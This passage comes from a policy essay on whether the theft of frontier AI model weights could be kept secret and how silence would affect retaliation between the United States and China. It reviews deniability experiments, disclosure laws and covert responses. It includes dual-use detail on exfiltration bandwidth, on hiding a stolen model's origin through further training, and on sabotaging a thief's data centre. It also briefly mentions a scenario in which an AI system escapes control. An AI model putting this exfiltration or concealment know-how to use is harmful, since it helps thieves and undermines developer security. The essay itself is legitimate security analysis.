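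These findings may also help explain a 2019 result from Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who found that the public was less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin point out that cyberattacks often take longer to discover and are harder to attribute, and they found that equally covert physical attacks also attracted less support for retaliation. Support may therefore depend less on whether an attack uses computers than on how long it takes to discover and how hard it is to attribute.

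A state can also distance itself from an attack by having someone else carry it out. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* (Williamson 2024) tested this in three surveys about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. The use of proxies modestly reduced how much Americans blamed the foreign government and how much they wanted sanctions on its senior leaders, but it did not change their attitudes towards more forceful responses. A state that hires criminal hackers to steal a model might therefore expect slightly less blame, but no less support for a forceful response.

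### More likely to escalate, but with less force

Sukin and Hedgecock tested a better-informed group, 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of whom were within two years of becoming army officers. The cadets read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that left four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians as casualties. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no known sponsor, and the attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack.

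Each cadet chose one response. The options were to use a physical attack, a cyberattack or sanctions against either a state or the insurgents, to denounce the attack, or to do nothing.

The researchers counted a response as escalatory if it was more overt than the original attack, for example if a cadet answered a cyberattack with a physical one, or an attack by insurgents with an attack on Iran. By this measure, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5 per cent after an armed attack. After an attack by insurgents, 27.5 per cent escalated, compared with 13.5 per cent after an attack by the Iranian army.

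But the cadets wanted less forceful responses to the more deniable attacks. When the Iranian army was responsible, 27 per cent chose a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7 per cent did, even though 71 per cent of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

#### How both results can be true

Both results can be true because the researchers measured escalation relative to the original attack. Suppose attacks are ranked from 1 to 10 by how forceful and open they are. A cyberattack by insurgents might be a 2, and a cadet who answers it with a 4 has escalated. An armed attack by the Iranian army might be an 8, and a cadet who answers it with a 7 has de-escalated, even though that response is much more violent than the first cadet's.

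Sukin and Hedgecock think states have good reasons to behave this way. Escalating from a low level is less dangerous, so a government may be willing to go a little further than its attacker to discourage another attack. When the conflict is already severe, one more step could start a major war.

The list of responses also helped to produce the result. Cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because the list offered nothing more overt. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the imbalance and compare the answers with what random choices would have produced. After a cyberattack by insurgents sponsored by Iran, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, compared with 43 per cent if they had chosen at random. After an armed attack by the same insurgents, 9 per cent escalated, compared with 29 per cent at random. The pattern is therefore real, although the gap between 40.7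 and 5 per cent exaggerates it.

The coding has another weakness. The cyberattack caused the same casualties as the armed attack, so a cadet who answered it with a physical attack might have been matching the harm. Such a response would be more open than the cyberattack but not necessarily more severe.

The finding that deniable attacks draw less forceful responses is easier to compare with the tanker experiments, and is consistent with their results. It fits less well with Williamson's result that using proxies doesn't change attitudes towards forceful responses. One possible reason is that the cadets could choose only one response, and many who wanted to use force could do so by attacking the insurgents instead of Iran.

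The cadets' explanations suggest that many held back because they wanted to deter further attacks without starting a wider war. One favoured attacking the Iranian-backed group to get "the point across in the safest manner". Few mentioned how other people would judge the response. These explanations support the idea that informed people treat deniable attacks as less serious, but give little support to the idea that they hold back because the public is calm. A majority in every group still chose some kind of military response.

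### From denials to a victim's silence

Participants in all these experiments knew that an attack had taken place. Voters can't demand retaliation for a theft that their government has successfully hidden, but it is much less clear how much pressure the government avoids by hiding it, or what happens when a newspaper finds out. After a leak, the attacker's denial and the victim state's refusal to comment might both create doubt, but the victim state's own voters may find its silence suspicious or weak.

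The experiments also concern attacks that cause harm directly. Sunken ships and dead soldiers are easier to picture than copied model weights, and people may feel less insulted by a theft than by a killing. They may still worry about reputation if they think an unpunished theft will encourage more.

Officials might react differently from the public. *Denying the Obvious* predicts that denials would calm officials too, by easing concerns about reputation and insult, but accepts that officials may have less doubt about who was responsible. Denials seem to have worked on the public mainly because of that doubt, so the strong-evidence experiment is probably the best guide to how people who have read the intelligence would react. The effect in that experiment was small. The West Point cadets know more about military strategy than most people, but they will start their careers as junior officers,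 who don't decide how to respond to China.

The tanker experiments also don't show how much hawkish pressure a president would face. They measured which responses people preferred, but did not ask whether people would turn against a president who chose a milder one. Participants read the story without hearing politicians argue about it. In a real crisis, opposition leaders would tell voters that the denial was a lie and that the president was weak, which might cancel out a calming effect of a few points.

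### How to test silence about a theft

An experiment could show members of the public a newspaper report, backed by technical evidence, that China copied the weights of a leading American model eight months earlier. Researchers would then vary the American government's position. One group would read that the government confirmed the theft and blamed China, a second that it refused to comment, and a third that it had known for months and deliberately kept quiet. A control group would read a similar article about AI that didn't mention a theft.

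Comparing the control group with the group that read a confirmation would show how much pressure to retaliate a government avoids by keeping the theft completely secret. Comparing the confirmation group with the group that read a refusal to comment would show whether official silence still helps after a leak. The responses of the group that learned of the cover-up would show what the government risks by hiding the theft.

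Researchers should ask participants whether they support sanctions or other retaliation, and whether they would disapprove of a president who did nothing. They should ask separately whether American companies ought to develop AI faster with less safety testing, because silence could affect support for retaliation and support for faster development differently. They could also tell some participants that the thieves had deleted the company's own copy of the weights, to test whether people react more strongly when the weights are lost than when they are only copied.

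The experiment would need to be large to detect a small effect. If scores vary as much as they did in the tanker experiments, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point effect would require about 700 people per group, compared with about 30 for a 14-point effect.

A separate experiment should use former national security officials and congressional staff. All of them would read the same secret briefing containing conclusive evidence that China had stolen the weights. Half would be told that the theft was front-page news, and the other half would be told that nobody outside the government knew. If leaders retaliate because of public pressure, the group told it was secret should recommend milder responses. If both groups recommended the same response, hiding the theft from voters would probably do little to restrain the people who decide.

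Other officials could play the thief's government. Researchers would tell them that the United States had discovered the theft and said nothing, then ask whether the Americans wanted to avoid a conflict or would tolerate another theft. The officials might well give both answers, as Eisenhower's advisers could have when the Soviets stopped protesting the U-2 flights.

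## Whether a theft of model weights could be kept secret

Two governments can keep a theft quiet only while everyone else who knows about it also keeps quiet. The people who knew about the Soviet pilots in Korea were mostly soldiers and officials. The first people to learn of a theft of model weights might well be employees of a private company, who can resign, talk to reporters or join a competitor. The thief may also end up using the model where strangers can recognise it.

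### Who would find out

A developer has its best chance of noticing a theft while the weights are being copied out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. Security staff then have few exits to watch, and the large size of the files makes a transfer easier to notice.

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out over 30 days would require a steady 6 megabits per second, roughly what one high-definition video stream uses. An alert security team might spot the transfer, but it could also go unnoticed among a large company's ordinary traffic. An employee who carried the files out on a drive would create no outgoing network traffic.

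RAND's 2024 report on securing weights ranked security from level 1, enough to stop amateurs, to level 5, enough to stop the most capable attackers in the world. Delaney and Acharya noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. The levels measure how well a company can stop a theft, but a company that cannot stop a capable state from stealing its weights will probably often fail to notice the theft too.

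If security staff suspected a theft, they would tell executives and lawyers, who might hire outside investigators and ask the cloud provider for its logs. The board would probably hear as well. A few dozen people could know within a week, most of them bound by employment contracts rather than state secrecy laws. Outsiders may also find a weakness first. According to Delaney and Acharya, security researchers did so in January 2025, when they discovered a way into DeepSeek's databases.

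The American government might not learn of a theft. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that a federal agency regularly interview employees of AI companies, place auditors inside the companies, and run a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency. In the paper's scenario about an AI system that escapes control, worried employees don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. An engineer who suspected that her employer was hiding a theft could have the same problem.

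An intelligence agency might instead discover the theft by finding the weights on a foreign server or overhearing foreign officials discuss them. The theft should then stay secret longer, because the first people to know about it handle secrets professionally. But the agency may need the developer's help to confirm that the files are genuine, since only the developer has the original to compare them with.

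On the thief's side, the hackers, their superiors, and the engineers who get the model running also know about the theft. The victim can't control what they say, and one of them might defect or boast.

### What the thief's use gives away

In case A, where the thief stores and studies the copy, the theft is most likely to become known through a leak on the victim's side or a spy on the thief's side.

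In case B, where the thief uses the model for its own research, more people have to work with it. Their managers could tell them it was built domestically, but some researchers would probably guess that it was stolen. Developers usually train a model to give its name and developer, and a stolen copy would keep doing so until someone trained it not to.

In case C, where the thief deploys the model visibly, the developer could send the same few thousand questions to its own model and to the suspect service, then compare the answers. Models trained separately by different companies will differ in their wording and mistakes, even if they are equally capable, so a close match across thousands of answers would be suspicious. The developer could also train its model in advance to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a rival's service.

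The thief can obscure the signs that its model is a copy by training it further. The theft would be harder to hide if the thief published the weights, because the developer could then compare them directly with its own.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, makes the behavioural evidence much harder to interpret. The first model may pick up the second's style, its errors and even its name. The House Homeland Security Committee has concluded that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models on a large scale, so if a Chinese model sounded like an American one, there would be a familiar explanation less serious than weight theft. The thief could offer that explanation in public, and an American government that wanted to avoid a crisis could accept it.

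To recognise a stolen model, someone must also know the original. Delaney and Acharya argue that a state would need to steal internal models soon after training to reach the frontier, since waiting for the public release would put it months behind. Outsiders have never used those internal models, so only the developer's staff could recognise a stolen one.

Still, the origins of a model on sale can attract attention quickly. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) described a congressional inquiry into Composer 2, a recently released model that the American company Anysphere had reportedly built on a Chinese one, although nobody had accused Anysphere of theft. A state that sold access to a stolen model would face at least as much scrutiny, and the original developer would help investigate.

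### The breach that OpenAI kept quiet

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its models from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored the models.

The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it. According to the newspaper, executives had told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed that the hacker was a private individual and that the breach did not threaten national security. Delaney and Acharya also say the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government.

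Some employees, however, worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. One who had warned the board about foreign espionage later left the company and alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times published its account.

The secret therefore lasted about 15 months after much of the workforce had heard it. That is longer than one might expect, though the breach was much less serious than a theft of weights and reporters had less reason to look for it. The secret came out because people inside the company disagreed about how much the breach mattered. That disagreement would probably be sharper if a rival state stole weights.

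The executives also made the decision without the government. If they had been wrong about the hacker, American officials would not have known about a foreign operation.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules bear most directly on whether a developer has to report a theft. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Does a theft that injures nobody count? | Who hears about it | Deadline | Is the report confidential? |
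|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | Yes, if it is material to a listed company | Investors and the public | Four business days after the company decides it is material | No, but the attorney general can delay it |
| California's SB 53 | Generally no | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Generally no | A new state office called DIGIT | 72 hours | Yes |
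| EU code of practice | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Five days | Yes |

California and New York also require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident that meets their definitions poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

#### Companies with shareholders

The securities rule is the only one of the four that would make a theft public. It requires companies listed on American stock markets to disclose material incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. As *sec cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* explains, the company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It does not have to name a culprit. The deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material,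 so it can investigate first, but it must not delay that decision unreasonably.

The attorney general can postpone the announcement if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by another 30 and then, in extraordinary circumstances, by 60 more. After those 120 days, the company needs permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to stay silent. To get any postponement, the company has to make sure the Justice Department knows about the theft.

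The rule may not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most likely targets. Alper's story on Representative Khanna's letters gave stock tickers for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI but not for either of them, which suggests that neither was publicly listed at the end of September 2026. A listed cloud company that stored their weights might still have to decide whether a theft was material to its own investors.

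#### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a state copied the weights and used them quietly for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53.

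A theft might still count in two cases. If someone used the stolen model to hurt people, the developer would have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering the harm. A theft could also count if an AI system carried out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The statute includes intangible property, but a lawyer could argue that a developer that still has its weights has not lost them.

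A report under SB 53 would not necessarily reveal much. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to identify who was responsible. The report is exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass it to the federal government but must first consider national security. From 2027 the state will also publish an annual summary that leaves out names and anything that would harm national security.

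SB 53 restricts false assurances more than silence. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a description of how it protects unreleased weights. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows that description, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So a large developer could say nothing about a theft, but it might break the law if it told the public it had followed its security rules when it knew it had not.

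New York's RAISE Act will treat theft in the same way. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that developers must disclose stolen weights to the state only if someone dies or is injured, and that the state's public records law does not cover the reports. The main difference is speed, as developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened or learning facts that make it reasonable to think so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

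An earlier version of the RAISE Act was apparently broader. A National Law Review summary, which seems to describe that version, lists theft of model weights as a reportable incident without requiring an injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, aligned several definitions with California's.

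DIGIT may send even confidential reports to other authorities and will publish an annual summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help other states prepare for an attack, but officials in each of those states could then leak the reports. Infobae notes that Illinois has a similar law starting in 2027 that also requires independent audits. An auditor might discover a theft that the developer had not reported.

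#### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is closer to what a government worried about theft would want. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their most capable models to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt. The code specifically mentions the exfiltration of weights. The AI Office has to protect confidential information.

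Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. All developers of the most capable models on the EU market have a separate legal duty to report serious incidents, but the law defines these mainly by the harm they cause. It is also less clear how the code would apply to a model that the developer had never released in Europe.

If a state stole a model's weights from an unlisted Californian developer without injuring anyone, neither the securities rule nor SB 53 would require the developer to tell any American authority. But if the developer had signed the European code, it might have to tell officials in Brussels within the week. Those officials could then learn of the theft before the White House did, and an American president who wanted to keep it secret would depend on them not to disclose it.

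### Questions from Congress

On 30 September 2026 Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for details of the security measures protecting them. He argued that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies.

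Khanna's request covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, so full answers would reveal more than any of the disclosure laws require. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Their silence is little evidence of whether there was anything to report, because a company with no thefts or attempts to disclose might still prefer not to describe its defences to a reporter, and it could answer Khanna privately.

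Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party and its allies plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January, Democratic committee leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, which are harder to put off than a letter from one member.

Lau and colleagues also describe a new group of House members who want to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. The group plans to use contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress. Separately, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting. A duty to report weight theft confidentially would make the government more likely to learn of a theft and be able to decide what to say about it,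 but it would also make the theft harder to keep from hawks in Congress.

### When the risk of exposure is worth taking

A government that knows about a theft has to weigh the benefit of silence against the chance that the news gets out. In a simple model of this choice, where any numbers are only illustrative, let D be the harm from disclosing the theft now, S the harm from staying silent, B the extra backlash if someone exposes the concealment, and p the probability of exposure.

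A government that discloses pays D. A government that stays silent pays S whatever happens. If the secret gets out, it also pays D, because the public now knows about the theft, and B, because the public knows that officials hid it. The expected cost of silence is S + p(D + B), which is lower than D when:

p < (D − S)/(D + B)

With D = 10, S = 2 and B = 6, the threshold is 8/16, or 0.5, so silence is the better choice if the chance of exposure is below 50%. If the backlash would be much worse, with B = 22, the threshold falls to 8/32, or 0.25. The lower threshold may be more realistic if Weeks is right that voters punish leaders who seem both passive and evasive.

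If enough people know about the theft, p could pass either threshold. Suppose each of them has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak among n people that year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 25 per cent with 29 people and 50 per cent with 69. An investigation at a large AI company could easily involve that many.

But 1 per cent is a guess, and it is probably too high for intelligence officials. The American estimate of July 1952 that described the Soviet role in Korea went to more than a dozen offices, and the secret outlasted the war. The figure may be too low for employees who think their company is hiding something dangerous.

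The model leaves out the value of delay. A few months of silence would give investigators time to trace the thief and repair the company's defences, and an old theft may cause less anger than a recent one, as probably happened with the stolen personnel records. Suppose waiting halves the harm from disclosure, so that exposure adds 5 instead of 10. The threshold then rises from 0.5 to about 0.73 with the milder backlash, but only from 0.25 to about 0.30 with the harsher one. Delay therefore helps a government much less if it expects the public to be furious about the cover-up.

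Waiting can also make things worse, because the thief may have moved from case A to case C by the time the public hears of the theft. The chance of exposure also grows with time. A government may therefore do better to stay silent for a few months and then announce the theft itself than to disclose it immediately or try to keep it secret permanently.

There is also no single decision-maker. For the developer, D might consist of lost customers and lawsuits, while for the president it might consist of demands to punish China. The developer might therefore announce a theft that the president would rather keep quiet, or hide one that he would want to know about.

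## Whether silence would restrain retaliation for a theft

Suppose American officials know that China has copied the weights of a leading model, the public doesn't know, and the president would like to avoid a confrontation. The case for expecting silence to hold back retaliation rests on four premises:

1. Both governments want the dispute contained.
2. The pressure to retaliate comes mainly from people who don't yet know about the theft.
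3. The government can keep them from knowing for long enough.
4. The thief reads the silence as restraint, and not as weakness or ignorance.

The first three conditions would be enough to restrain retaliation for a single theft. The fourth matters afterwards, because a thief that mistakes restraint for weakness will probably steal again, and the president would find a second theft harder to overlook. Restraint would therefore last only if all four conditions were true. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 24 per cent (0.7⁴).

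### Do both governments want to contain it?

The Trump administration has often avoided punishing Chinese technology companies. In 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, whose members American companies cannot supply without a licence. By June 2026 the Commerce Department still had not published the additions. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) attributes the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The department had not added anyone to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

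China also seems to want limits. NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models* reports that when China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in July 2026 over American accusations of distillation, it tied them to "any action that causes substantive harm to Chinese interests". The accusations alone apparently didn't meet that condition.

But the United States was being patient about offences it could tolerate. American officials had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and trying to obtain restricted chips, neither of which threatened to end the American lead overnight. A stolen copy of an unreleased model might end it that quickly, and Schuessler's objection about powers that can't tolerate losing would then apply.

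The premise that both governments badly want to avoid a fight also makes silence less necessary, because they may manage to avoid one even if the theft becomes public. Silence changes the outcome only if the president wants restraint but is too weak politically to insist on it in public. The premise would be false if officials who learned of a theft in secret chose a response they expected to cause an open confrontation.

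### Where the pressure comes from

Publicity can add to the pressure on a government. In November 2026 the press reported suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Beijing called the allegation unfounded. Lawmakers from both parties cited the scandal as they pushed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House backing, had led a successful effort to remove a similar measure. This time, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

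These hawks predated the scandal. The Senate had already put all three bills into its version of the defence bill, and Democrats, many of whom supported the bills, had just won control of Congress. Publicity seems to have helped the hawks mainly by weakening Nvidia, which had strongly opposed such controls. A theft kept secret would not give hawks that opportunity.

However, many of the people most likely to demand retaliation would know about a theft anyway. The argument over blacklisting DeepSeek took place largely inside the government. One group of officials approved the penalty, and another, including Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for the list, held it back. Voters played no visible part. The president's security advisers, some members of the congressional intelligence committees and the developer's executives would probably know about a theft of weights.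 If the pressure to retaliate comes from them, hiding the theft from everyone else would do little to reduce it.

This is probably the weakest of the four premises. It would be false if, in the experiment proposed earlier, the former officials recommended the same penalties whether or not the public knew.

### How long is long enough?

The secrecy can be temporary. If the stolen model was already on the market, half a year might be enough. If recent trends held, Chinese laboratories would have had a comparable model by then anyway, so hawks would have less to be angry about. The silence would need to last longer if the model was unreleased.

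Governments have recently kept related secrets for about that long. The blacklist approvals of 2025 stayed out of the press until June 2026. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials privately warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Reuters revealed the warning in November, in a story that Khaleej Times published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

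But both secrets came out through anonymous sources, and neither was as explosive as a theft of weights. The developer's staff would also know about a theft, and they are harder to keep quiet than officials. Acting on the theft would spread the secret, because the government can't plan sanctions, brief Congress or complain to Beijing without telling more people.

The premise would fail if reporters usually learned of such incidents within weeks. It would also fail if voters were as angry about a year-old theft as about a week-old one, because delaying disclosure would then only postpone the pressure to retaliate.

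### What the thief would conclude

After reports that the United States was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek, Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that this was "a positive signal" for relations (*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). Some people in China therefore interpret American inaction as goodwill, or at least find it useful to say so. But they were responding to a newspaper report about withheld penalties, which is easier to interpret than silence about a theft.

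A rival can also take advantage of restraint. A September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from recent American models by mid-2026. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that distillers have little reason to stop because they expect large benefits and almost no downside. Eisenhower's advisers reasoned similarly when the Soviets stopped protesting about the U-2.

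If the thief might think nobody noticed the theft, the United States could tell Beijing privately what it knows, as it did about distillation in Chengdu. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting where the conduct was theft, and made no concrete commitments. A private warning about stolen weights would at least remove any doubt that the United States knew, but it might also help the thief work out how the United States found out.

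A second theft soon after such a warning would suggest that the thief took silence as permission. Intercepted messages in which the thief's officials said so would be better evidence, since the second theft might already have been under way when the warning arrived.

### Retaliating without saying why

Even without public pressure, a president might want to punish the theft to deter another or to reduce what the thief gained. Keeping the theft secret rules out some penalties but leaves several available.

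One form of retaliation is sabotage, in which American hackers could break into the data centre where the thief runs the copy and delete it or damage the machines. Deleting it would achieve little if the thief kept another copy offline, though repeated disruptions might slow the thief's work.

AI companies already use a mild form of hidden sabotage against distillation. The three agencies advised them to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, who would then train on worse material. Companies can also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Neither method works after a theft of weights, because the thief no longer needs to query the victim's model.

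The government could also impose sanctions and give a different reason for them, as officials considered doing after the 2015 theft of personnel records. One available reason is helping to modernise China's military. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, for this in January 2025.

Export controls may be the best way to disguise retaliation, because the United States tightens them regularly. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to provide Chinese firms with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, rents much of its computing power overseas. A person familiar with the company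 told Reuters that losing all of that access could lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

There is no sign that the rule was a punishment for a secret theft, but outsiders couldn't have told if it had been. The rule could hurt a Chinese developer far more than criminal charges against hackers who will never visit the United States.

### Would hidden retaliation be easier to contain?

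Hidden retaliation makes it easier for the target's leader not to respond, as Israel tried to make it for Assad. A Chinese leader whose data centre had mysteriously failed would not have to explain to anyone why he wasn't hitting back.

Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal describe a related advantage in *#SorryNotSorry* (2021). They observe that states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility, either refusing to comment or saying something that sounds like a denial but leaves the possibility open. Brown and Fazal argue that by remaining a suspect, a state can make rivals take its abilities and resolve more seriously without the risk of escalation that an admission would bring. If the United States sabotaged the data centre and declined to comment, Chinese officials might suspect American involvement and hesitate to attempt another theft, but they would not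 face an open challenge.

The thief's leaders would have to guess why the sabotage had happened as well as who had done it. If they didn't know that the United States had discovered the theft, they might mistake the sabotage for an unprovoked attack and retaliate. They might also think it was an accident, and then it would deter nothing. Hidden retaliation therefore works best alongside a private message explaining what it is for.

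The risk also depends on how tense relations already are. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that cyber operations tend to relieve pressure in peaceful times because they let leaders respond without killing anyone. In their example, Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019. President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have caused 150 casualties but let a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems go ahead, and Iran did not respond with violence. The New York Times reported the cyberattack on 22 June, so the choice of a non-lethal response probably did more than secrecy to keep the conflict small.

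Healey and Jervis also observe that states have responded mildly even to the most provocative cyberattacks, but note that some responses may be "covert and not yet known". The public cases leave out any responses that stayed secret, so they can't show how severe hidden retaliation has been.

Healey and Jervis are more worried about the long run. Over several decades, states have carried out steadily more aggressive cyber operations and built larger organisations for them. The main American cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. Iran built up its own cyber forces after the United States and Israel damaged its uranium enrichment plant with a cyberattack, and an American general described the buildup as a reaction to the attack. Healey and Jervis accept that they can prove direct retaliation for earlier incidents in only a few cases. Still, hidden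 responses that each seem moderate could gradually make both sides more aggressive.

In an acute crisis, they expect the effect on stability to reverse, because leaders have more opportunities to provoke or misread each other. Suppose the United States sabotaged a Chinese data centre during a confrontation over Taiwan. Chinese commanders might see it as the start of a wider attack, even if it was only delayed retaliation for a theft. A president who wanted to retaliate quietly would do better to wait for a calmer time.

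### When the United States spoke out about distillation

The dispute over distillation is the closest recent parallel to a publicised theft of weights. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google disclosed similar activity that month, and the White House addressed the issue in an April memo.

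The dispute escalated in July, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July with its threat of countermeasures. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that the ministry also claimed many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

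In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, naming six Chinese companies, calling distillation the core of their development strategy, and saying that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but defended distillation as a common practice, a reply somewhat like the ambiguous ones Brown and Fazal describe. It again threatened countermeasures only if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 25 September, just over two weeks later, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

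#### What publicity changed

Publicity seems to have made China's language harsher. In Chengdu its officials had at least discussed acting against theft, while in public the ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". This fits Kurizaki's argument that governments find it easier to make concessions in private. But the Chinese officials didn't concede anything definite in private either.

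Publicity did not prevent diplomacy or force the United States to impose sanctions quickly. Bessent had said only that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table", so the administration would not openly break a promise if it did nothing. The accusations didn't stop distillation. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 16 million in February, because it covered other developers too, but it is little evidence that public criticism deterred distillation.

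#### Penalties so far

By mid-October the government had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Another bill, introduced in October, would have a federal agency work with companies on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026), but it would not punish anyone.

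Measures aimed at China's access to chips have moved faster. The rule on overseas computing is already in force, and guidance from 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The three chip bills were not yet law in early December, but Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century.

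The accusations may have built support for these controls, but American officials had been tightening chip controls for years, and the Nvidia scandal and the November elections also helped the bills. It is therefore hard to say how far the controls are retaliation for distillation.

Just Security proposes a more open approach with three stages. The government would first blacklist DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If the companies continued their campaigns, it would cut off their access to American cloud computing for training AI and sanction individuals involved. The last stage would be full financial sanctions on the companies. At each stage, the government would say what the companies had to do to get the penalties lifted.

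This approach could cause its own escalation, since China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals. But it offers the target a way out, which a penalty with a false explanation doesn't. A Chinese company that loses its chips for an invented reason can't know that returning or deleting a stolen model would get them back.

### Why stolen weights would be different

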